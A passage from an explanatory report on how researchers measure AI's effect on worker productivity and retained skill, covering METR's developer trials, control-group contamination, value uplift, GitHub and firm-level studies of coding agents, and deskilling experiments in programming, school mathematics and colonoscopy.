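METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the true gain. That seems right for the effect of the missing people and tasks. In the first trial, the developers' forecasts were at least right about which tasks suited AI better, so the tasks they held back later were probably ones where AI would have saved more time. It is less clear whether the time records and the differences in quality raised or lowered the figures.

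The size of the gap is also uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD picked the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not focus on margins of error. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. TFD then estimated an overall speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the top of the sample. This is a reasonable way to see how much selection could matter, but the trial has no data on the missing half, so the true figure could be higher.

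METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It is also considering giving everyone the same task, which would stop participants from choosing what to submit. It could also randomise by developer, but expects this would make it harder to recruit people and detect an effect.

### Working without AI after years of using it

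Even if enough people agreed to work without AI, they would not perform as workers did in 2022. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that most software engineers now depend so much on AI that they are slower without it than engineers were before it existed. In its example, a task that took people 8 hours without AI in 2024 now takes them 20. If they can do it in 5 hours with AI, they are 4 times as fast as today's unaided engineers and 1.6 times as fast as those of 2024.

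A firm deciding whether to cancel its AI subscriptions should use the higher figure, because it would have to manage with the engineers it has now. An economist who wants to know how much engineers' output has grown since 2024 should use the lower one. Some of the extra time might disappear after a few weeks of practice, so a trial that takes AI away for an afternoon could overstate the effect of losing it permanently. The post gives no measurements of how much slower engineers have become, and the 20-hour figure may be far too high.

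*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a task would take without AI instead of measuring it. For example, writing a simple JavaScript interpreter might have taken someone in 2022 about 80 hours. Researchers would then only need to time people doing the same task with the latest AI. Nobody has to work without AI, and the same estimate can be reused as models change. But any error in the estimate distorts the result. If the true figure was 40 hours, every speed-up measured on that task will be twice as large as it should be. Comparisons between models would still be valid, since the error affects them all equally.

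### Comparing a new model with an old one

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually for a particular purpose.) Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best.

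People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The speed-up was therefore

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8.

This is a more useful measure than the difference in how fast the final scripts ran, because a reader can relate it to researchers' time. But the speed-up depends on the deadline. If people with Opus 4.6 had made all their progress in the first five hours, stopping the trial then would have given a speed-up of only 5 / 4.4, or about 1.1. A longer trial might also have given a different figure if they were still improving quickly at eight hours.

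The pilot's design is so far more convincing than its numerical result. The pilot measured hours of active human work, which is the right measure for a laboratory that is short of researchers but may miss time that an AI spends working alone. It also used a single task with an unusually clear goal. The newer model's lead could be larger or smaller on work that is harder to score, such as choosing which experiment to run. METR published the result as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports.

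It is tempting to chain such results together. If people with model 1 are s₁ times as fast as people without AI, and people with model 2 are s₂ times as fast as people with model 1, then

s₁ × s₂ = (time without AI / time with model 1) × (time with model 1 / time with model 2).

Multiplying the speed-up of model 1 over no AI by the speed-up of model 2 over model 1 gives the speed-up of model 2 over no AI, because the time with model 1 cancels out. This only works if the same kind of people do the same tasks to the same standard in both trials. METR's first trial found that AI made developers 0.84 times as fast, and the pilot found a factor of 1.8. Multiplying these gives 1.5, but that isn't a meaningful speed-up, because the trials used different tasks and no model appeared in both.

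Even trials that use the same models can mislead if the tasks cover only part of a job. Suppose a project takes 10 hours of coding and 10 hours of meetings, and three successive models each halve the coding time without shortening the meetings. Multiplying the results of three coding trials gives a speed-up of 8, which is correct for the coding, since it falls from 10 hours to 1.25. But the whole project falls only from 20 hours to 11.25, a speed-up of about 1.8.

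The required standard also tends to rise, because researchers will set harder goals for newer models when easy ones no longer distinguish between them. People without AI might never reach the latest standard, however long they had, and the speed-up over working without AI would then be undefined.

Errors also build up along the chain. If the measured speed-up is 1.5 in each of five trials, with an interval from 1.25 to 1.8, the product is 7.6. Its interval runs from about 5 to 11 if the errors are independent. If the same flaw inflates every trial's estimate by 10%, the product is 61% too high.

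A chain of comparisons is more trustworthy if researchers occasionally test it against people working without AI, because otherwise nobody can check whether it has drifted. They could give the same tasks to three groups, one with no AI, one with the old model and one with the new model. The tasks could be short and the pay high, so that more people would agree to work without AI.

### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

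People who agree to work without AI don't always do so. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports unusually detailed figures on this problem. The researchers told participants not to use outside help, once at the start and again just before the task, and anyone who left the page saw a pop-up reminder when they came back. Even so, 31% of the comparison group left the page during the task.

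Leaving the page doesn't prove that someone used AI. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the group. Another 7% had left the page and had a sudden jump in word count like those seen among people who had the AI assistant. Together that makes 13%, with 11% among less educated participants and 15% among the more educated. These checks would probably have missed someone who read an answer on their phone and typed it in slowly.

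A trial can partly correct for contamination if it records who really used AI:

effect of using AI = difference in average scores / difference in the share using AI.

In this experiment, the share using AI differed by about 70 percentage points between the groups. If their scores had differed by 14 points, the estimated effect of using AI would be 14 / 0.70 = 20 points. This correction assumes that being in the AI group affects scores only through the use of AI, which is doubtful if people try harder just because they were chosen. The result applies only to people who use AI when they have it and go without when told to, not to those who would use it regardless. Dividing by 0.70 also widens the margin of error, from ±7 points to ±10.

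When some people assigned to work without AI use it anyway, keeping everyone in their original group and correcting for actual use preserves the benefit of random assignment. Researchers should not simply remove the people who used AI, because that can bias the result. Suppose the group without AI has ten people, five who would score 40 unaided and five who would score 60, for an average of 50. If two of the weaker ones use AI and the researchers drop them, the average of the rest is 52.5. The AI group still has all its weaker members, so the estimated uplift is 2.5 points too low.

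Screen recordings are among the better ways to monitor AI use. Becker and colleagues checked 54 recordings of work that was meant to be AI-free in the first METR trial and found AI use in three, at least one of which looked accidental. They also found that in about 16% of recordings where AI was allowed, developers never prompted a model. But watching recordings takes a long time, and the team labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, covering 29% of the time the developers worked.

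Blocking access to AI prevents accidental use as well as cheating. In a supervised test of a few hours, researchers can provide computers that cannot reach AI services and collect phones at the door. This is much harder in a trial that lasts for weeks in people's own homes, where they have other devices. Researchers also have to check ordinary software for AI features, such as a code editor that completes whole functions, because blocking chatbots does not disable them.

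An amnesty can uncover AI use that monitoring misses. After the task, researchers ask participants whether they used AI and promise that an honest answer won't affect their pay. Without that promise, participants who would lose money by admitting it have a reason to lie. Announcing the amnesty only at the end is better, because participants who know about it in advance may take it as permission to use AI. Some will still deny using it, so the number who admit it is a minimum, which researchers can compare with recordings for a sample of participants.

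None of these measures stops AI from helping the comparison group through other people. A worker without AI may ask a colleague who has it, or copy a template that the colleague made with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends designs that allow for such spillovers, including *cluster randomisation*, in which researchers assign whole teams or offices to one condition. This keeps most of the sharing within a condition, but people in the same team tend to perform alike, so each extra member adds less information. If teams have *m* members and the correlation between teammates' scores is ρ (rho), the effective sample size is the number of people divided by

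1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 200 people in ten teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the sample size is divided by 2.9, so the trial is about as informative as one with 69 unconnected people.

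## Checking whether faster tasks become more valuable work

A trial can correctly measure how much faster people finish a set of tasks without showing how much more their work is worth. People who have AI start doing different tasks. Their finished work may also wait weeks for a colleague to check it, or turn out to be something nobody wanted.

### Three gains from one working day

In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of AI's effect on productivity. *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster AI makes people at the tasks they chose before they had it. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks they choose now that they have it. *Value uplift* compares the value of the work they choose with and without AI.

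In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting). Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. With AI, a pull request takes half an hour, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests.

| Tasks | Time without AI | Time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
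| Old: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 hours | 6 hours | +33% |
| New: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 hours | 8 hours | +50% |

To calculate value uplift, we also need to know what the work is worth. If

value = √(documents × pull requests),

then the day's value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or by 41%.

Value uplift must lie between the other two if the engineer always picks the most valuable mix of tasks, and if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. With AI, the old tasks take six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of each and produce a third more value. The engineer chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so value uplift is at least 33%.

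For the upper limit, take the AI away again. The new tasks would need 12 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do only two-thirds of each. The engineer could have done that before AI and preferred four of each. So two-thirds of the new day's value is no more than the old day's value, and value uplift is at most 50%. In general,

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the general version for any number of tasks. It is a classic result about the cost of living, with hours in place of money.

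The square root is only one assumption about what the work is worth. If every pull request needed its own document, the engineer would write five and a third of each, and all three measures would be 33%. If documents and pull requests were interchangeable, the engineer would write 16 pull requests and no documents, and value would double.

The range gets much wider when AI has a bigger effect on one task. In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. Under the same value formula, the best use of ten hours is five documents and one pull request without AI, and five of each with AI.

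| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 10 hours / 6 hours | +67% |
| Value | √(5 × 5) / √(5 × 1) | +124% |
| New tasks | 30 hours / 10 hours | +200% |

The new-task figure is so high because it includes five hours' worth of work for each of the four extra pull requests. The engineer could have spent five hours writing each one before and chose not to, so each was worth less than five hours of work.

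METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it much faster. One of the two researchers who wrote *Formal Uplift* started building personal apps when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had built almost none before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Suppose someone spends one hour of a 40-hour week on an app that would have taken 100 hours without AI, and the other 39 hours are unchanged. The week's tasks would have taken 139 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 139 / 40, or about 3.5. But if the app is worth as much as three hours of their usual work, the value of the week rises from 40 to 42 hours of usual work, or by 5%. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may help explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. This is plausible, but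 they don't test it.

### When the ordering fails

The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly. METR's own first trial gives reason to doubt this, since the developers in it thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. People may also use AI on a task to learn the tool for later. Employees may not be trying to produce what their employer values most. There is also no natural way to divide a day's work into tasks, and a different division can give different figures.

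If these assumptions fail badly enough, value uplift can fall outside the range. Suppose AI lengthens a pull request from an hour to 1.2 hours, but the engineer enjoys using it and spends six hours a day on pull requests. The engineer then completes five pull requests and has time for two documents. The engineer is 9% slower on the old tasks and 12.5% slower on the new ones, but the value of the day falls by 21%, from 4 to √(2 × 5) = 3.16.

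Trials come closest to measuring uplift on new tasks when people bring their current work, as they did in METR's developer trials. To measure uplift on old tasks, researchers would need a record of what people did before AI, such as a firm's task list from 2021. Neither approach measures the value of the work, so researchers have to look at what it produces.

### From lines of code to finished software

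Software is a good field for studying this because each stage of production leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers save changes in batches called *commits* and submit them in *pull requests*. Each project has its own *repository*, and its developers occasionally publish a version for people to use, called a *release*.

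The researchers worked out when each developer first used an AI tool, from Microsoft's records or from traces the tools leave in public code. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They chose matches from a year earlier because many developers who seemed to work without AI in 2025 were probably using it in private. They then compared how much each developer's weekly output changed from their own earlier average. If an adopter's output doubled and the match's rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be 90%.

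The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Repositories worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer (2025) | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents working independently (2025) | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not measured |

Even the agents that increased lines of code more than eightfold raised releases by only 20%. Part of that gap exists because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. But longer code can't explain why pull requests rose by 65%, much more than releases, since neither count depends on length.

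The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, add up the effects of all three generations of tools. The researchers estimated those effects on different people in different years, so they never observed the whole gain in any one group.

The figures also give the average of developers' percentage changes, which can differ greatly from the change in total output. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average change is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 13%. This matters here because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% in commits from agents working alongside them, while the most active quarter gained 62%. The release figures exclude most developers, because they leave out anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, including people who then shipped a first product thanks to AI.

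Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking and planning. When they fit it to the autocomplete results, they find that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. With their estimates, the model becomes

B = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where A is the factor by which the previous stage's output has grown, B is the factor for the next stage, and human effort stays the same. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that in for A gives 1.54 for the number of files changed, and putting 1.54 in gives 1.30 for commits. Three more steps give 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. In this model, an infinite supply of code would add less than half a percentage point to the gain in releases.

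The close match isn't independent evidence, because the researchers chose the model's constants to fit these same numbers. Agents did better than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing the pull request. If AI gets good at reviewing and releasing software too, the gap between code and releases could narrow.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Chrome extensions followed a similar pattern.

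The new apps may be worse, or they may be just as good and compete for the same limited attention. The researchers can't tell which, but they conclude that the new apps brought consumers little benefit. That seems too strong, because an app that someone builds for their own use may be worth the hour it took even if it never gets ten ratings. The study also leaves out software that firms write for internal use.

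### Extra code and the wait for review

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies instead of individual developers. Its data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineers' work. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, including code changes, meetings and completed tasks, between January 2021 and March 2026.

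The firms adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton use this *staggered adoption*, much as the customer-service study did, to compare over the same months firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet. If one firm's output grows by 15% in its first six months with agents, and a later adopter's grows by 10% in those same months, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. The full analysis combines many such comparisons.

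| | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects were statistically significant for agents, but only the effect on commits was significant for assistants, which suggest code as people type or answer questions in a chat.

Chen and Stratton measured output by counting the tasks that firms marked as finished in Jira, a project-tracking program, and the projects they completed. Firms mark a task as finished once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted AI, but neither rise was statistically significant. The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%, but are consistent with anything from no gain to a fairly useful one.

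Firms could have been finishing the same number of tasks but taking on bigger ones. To check, the researchers trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed. This is some evidence that tasks didn't get bigger, but such a program may miss improvements that don't show in a task's description.

The records also suggest that the extra code was delayed in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Having more code to read need not raise that share, so the code reaching reviewers was probably worse or harder to understand.

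A firm could also benefit by producing the same output with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimates are consistent with a fall of up to 2.9% in total staff and up to 13.8% in engineers. If output had risen by 12% while the number of engineers fell by 13.8%, output per engineer would have risen by 30%. A gain that large is unlikely, because both figures are at the limit of what the data allow, but the study can't rule out a moderate one.

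*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November with data to August 2026, and that it now covers 655 firms. The estimates may have changed, especially for agents, which improved a lot over those months.

### What the two studies can show about cause

Neither study assigned AI at random. Developers may try a new tool just as they start a big project, which would raise their output even without the tool. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two products without AI. They estimated that a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits and that Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Docker may make developers more productive, but even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the 109% increase for agents working alongside developers would remain.

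A comparison group from the previous year creates a different problem, because anything else that raised activity on GitHub between the two years will look like an effect of AI. Chen and Stratton compare firms over the same months, so a change that affects all firms equally cancels out. But engineers at firms that haven't adopted AI may use it anyway, which would make AI's effect look smaller.

When a firm adopts AI depends partly on how long its lawyers and security staff take to approve it, which has little to do with how busy any one engineer is. This makes Chen and Stratton's comparison somewhat more convincing. Still, firms that adopt early may be better run or growing faster, and might have pulled ahead without AI.

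Studying whole firms also captures the extra work that one person's AI use creates for colleagues. Suppose Maya uses an agent to write ten extra pull requests, and Tom spends five hours reviewing them instead of doing his own work. A study of the firm's finished work would reflect both effects, whereas a study of individual adopters would count Maya's extra pull requests but might miss Tom's lost hours.

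The two studies' gains in code, 741% and 30%, are far apart partly because of how they were measured. The larger figure averages the individual percentage gains of people who chose to use agents, many of whom had written little public code before. The smaller one covers everyone at a firm, including engineers who hardly used the tool. If agents raised users' output by 60% and half the engineers used them, the firm's output would rise by 30%.

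It is encouraging that such different methods both find large gains in code and much smaller ones in finished software. Chen and Stratton provide better evidence that review is the reason, because they observe reviews directly, while Demirer and colleagues infer a human bottleneck from the pattern of gains. A trial could test this by giving agents to a random subset of teams and tracking all the teams' finished work for several months. It could also give some teams extra reviewers. If review is the bottleneck, those teams should gain more from the agents.

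### Comparing work of the same quality

People can work faster by doing a worse job, so researchers can either give everyone the same amount of time and compare quality, or set a quality standard and measure how long people take to reach it. The second is usually easier to interpret because hours are easier to price than points on a grader's scale.

Blind graders use a fixed standard to decide whether each piece is good enough to use. If it isn't, someone fixes it, and the researchers add the time spent fixing it to the total. The standard has to cover correctness as well as good writing, as the consultants' brand case showed.

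Some faults appear only later, so researchers also need to follow the work after people start using it. Suppose the average code change takes these amounts of time:

| Hours per change | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4 | 2 |
| Review | 1 | 1.5 |
| Later repairs | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

A trial that timed only the writing of the code would measure a speed-up of 2, but the speed-up is 1.2 with review and repairs included.

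To compare defects fairly, researchers should follow both groups' code for the same period, perhaps three months, because older code has had more time to fail. They should count defects per completed task, not per line. If AI solves a problem in 1,000 lines instead of 500 and both versions have two bugs, the AI version has half as many bugs per line but is no better. Researchers should also weight defects by severity and check how heavily people use each piece of software, because bugs in code that nobody runs stay hidden.

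*Rework* is the share of accepted work that people soon rewrite or remove. It can reveal problems that are never recorded as bugs, such as code too confusing to build on. But people also rewrite good code when a customer asks for something new, and when code is quick to produce, it makes sense to throw away more drafts. Researchers can ask someone who doesn't know whether AI was involved to judge which rewrites in a sample corrected a fault.

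Neither of the two large studies holds quality constant in this way. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Chen and Stratton have better evidence from reviews, but a stricter reviewer could also produce more comments and revisions. The counts overstate the gains if quality fell, but they miss some of the benefit if AI led people to write more tests or clearer instructions.

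### Outcomes for workers, firms and governments

For a worker whose boss sets the tasks, uplift on those tasks is the most useful figure because it shows how much time AI frees up. Value uplift is more useful for freelancers and researchers, who choose their own work. They can estimate it roughly by asking how many hours of the work they did before AI they would trade for what they now produce with AI in a week. The answer is subjective, but it helps them avoid counting a hundred hours saved on an app they would never have built without AI.

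A firm should measure finished work that customers use or pay for, at a fixed standard of quality and for the whole team, then subtract what the AI costs. Lines of code and pull requests are useful for finding where work piles up, but they make poor targets because engineers told to double their pull requests can split each change into two. If code is piling up in review, the firm may gain more from freeing up experienced reviewers than from buying a faster coding tool.

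For economic policy, the total value of goods and services a country produces per hour worked, adjusted for prices and quality, is a better measure than the sum of the gains that firms report. If a new app takes all its users from an older one, its maker gains but the country may not. Output per hour responds slowly, and many things besides AI affect it, so studies of firms remain useful as an early sign. A government worried about how much AI is speeding up AI research needs a different measure, such as how soon researchers reach a fixed scientific goal, because a laboratory could produce far more code without making discoveries much faster.

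## Testing skill after the AI is taken away

Staff who produce more valuable work with AI may also learn less from doing it. "Greater capability" can mean that people do more while they have the tool, or that they can do more without it afterwards. A study can find a gain in one and a loss in the other. Suppose two groups of trainees spend a month on the same kind of work, one with AI and one without, and everyone then takes a test without AI:

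| | Score during the work | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| **Worked with AI** | 80 | 50 |
| **Worked without AI** | 60 | 58 |

Using AI raises scores by 20 points during the month and lowers them by 8 points on the test. Most of the trials described so far measured only the kind of result in the first column. The second column shows *retained skill*, which is what people can do without AI after a period of using it.

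### Four measurements

To detect both effects, researchers test everyone without AI, randomly assign them to work with or without it, test everyone again without AI, and repeat that test some time later with new questions. For the trainees, the full results might be:

| Stage | Worked with AI | Worked without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before, no AI | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| The work itself | 80 | 60 | +20 |
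| Test straight afterwards, no AI | 50 | 58 | −8 |
| Test three months later, no AI | 48 | 50 | −2 |

The first test shows that the trainees with AI didn't lose any skill but learned more slowly, improving by 10 points while the others improved by 18. A study that ended when the work did would find only the 20-point gain. One that ended with the next test would find an 8-point gap between the groups, most of which later disappears, though in another study it might grow.

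The first test matters even more when people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for the rest. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the researchers also modelled each person's initial ability.

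Measuring people's performance with AI is a poor substitute for testing them later without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a board-game experiment in which players with AI finished with an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it. The AI group had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI, although they rated their own success higher. Players who did best with AI tended to do worse in those later rounds.

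People who have just lost access to a helpful AI may score low partly because they don't feel like trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people. After the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 76% of the problems and the comparison group solved 89%, but the AI group also skipped more problems. Testing people on another day would help to separate low motivation from a lack of skill.

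### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a randomised experiment from Anthropic with 52 programmers. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

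According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the summary's 17. The reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so the loss could be small or very large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

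The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how the library works. This is plausible because some of the errors involved the same concepts as the quiz.

Seven people asked the AI only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Four people had the AI write everything and averaged 39%. But these groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, those who asked questions may have been more curious programmers to begin with.

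The quiz came minutes after the tasks, and there was no later test. Participants earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that depended on it. In the first pilot, 35% of people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, after stricter warnings. Some also used AI on the quiz, so their scores didn't measure retained skill. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

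### Mathematics practice with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, conducted in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The researchers assigned each class to practise with its books and notes, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or a tutoring version of that chatbot. The tutoring version had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

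| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, which alone would have made it look like a very effective teaching tool, but it had no detectable effect on exam scores.

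Bastani and colleagues think the exam loss came mainly from students asking for solutions instead of working them out. GPT-4's mistakes could also have misled students, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but the study found that the loss was not clearly larger on problems where it made more mistakes. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not believe they had learned less.

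The tutoring version differed from the ordinary one in both its correct solutions and its hints, so the experiment can't show which prevented the loss. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that could make copying more tempting. The exam came in the same session as the practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing people after AI help, cautions that neither this experiment nor the one with programmers establishes a lasting loss of skill.

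### When AI teaches something lasting

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, took all four measurements and found a gain. Their 211 participants were undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student took a short test on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing, then had 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay. Half could use any AI tool. Everyone took a test without AI straight afterwards, and 204 of them took another about a week later.

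On the first of these tests, students without AI got 56.3% right, and those who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, their lead was 5.1 points, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often used AI to explain concepts. Students who mostly had it write for them produced slightly better essays at first, but that advantage disappeared when they had to write alone.

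The first test after studying had only five questions, and some students with AI broke the rules on it, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. A week is also short compared with a career. Still, this is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. Incentives may explain part of the contrast with the programmers, because only the students could win money for correct test answers.

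Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, which showed an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often occurred where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it was designed to coach them. Many of the experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to how much employees will learn when using an ordinary chatbot under deadline pressure.

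### Endoscopists on days without AI

AI could also weaken skills that people already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 Polish doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021, their four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

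The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The number of examinations, including those with AI, also rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

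If the drop is real, it also complicates measuring what AI adds. After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which was 2.9 percentage points above their rate without AI in the same months but 3.1 points below their rate before they had the software. A randomised trial during those months could have found a benefit from AI even though patients were no better off than before.

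A Norwegian trial found no lasting change in how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across after a period with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
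| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but neither group's rate after AI was clearly different from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may wear off.

That could be right, but the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no group that never used AI. Less experienced doctors would normally improve over a trial lasting years, so an unchanged detection rate could hide slower learning.

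There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

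### If the AI is always available

People who will always have AI may not need to be able to work without it. If the trainees in the first example lose access 1% of the time, their 8-point loss of unaided skill lowers their average by 0.08 points, which is trivial compared with a gain of 20 points. For much routine work, this is a good reason not to worry about the lost skill.

An average is less reassuring when failures during an outage do serious harm. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots limit their use of autopilot to keep the skills they need when it fails. A hospital that loses its network during an emergency also needs staff who can manage without the software.

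People need skill to check an AI's work even when the AI is available. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 10% of its work. A reviewer who catches 60% of them leaves errors in 4% of the work, while one who catches 40% leaves errors in 6%, or 50% more. The programmers' low scores on finding faults are therefore worrying. The problem shrinks as AI gets more accurate, and keeping checking skills may be worth little on tasks where people already fail to improve on the AI's answers.

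A firm may not notice that its junior staff are learning less until it needs them to replace its senior reviewers, because their output won't necessarily reveal the problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but have acquired very different skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies a similar gap in data on AI use, where it is much easier to see people applying skills they already have than acquiring new ones.

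Researchers could test the "always available" argument by adding a final task on which everyone has AI. People who practised with AI may have gained AI literacy, so they might do better than those who practised without it, even if they know less about the subject. If they do worse, the skills they lack matter even when they have AI. None of the three main studies included this comparison. To measure directly how well people check AI output, researchers could give both groups AI-written work with known mistakes, then count the mistakes they find and the correct parts they reject.

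## Sizing a study when success is rare

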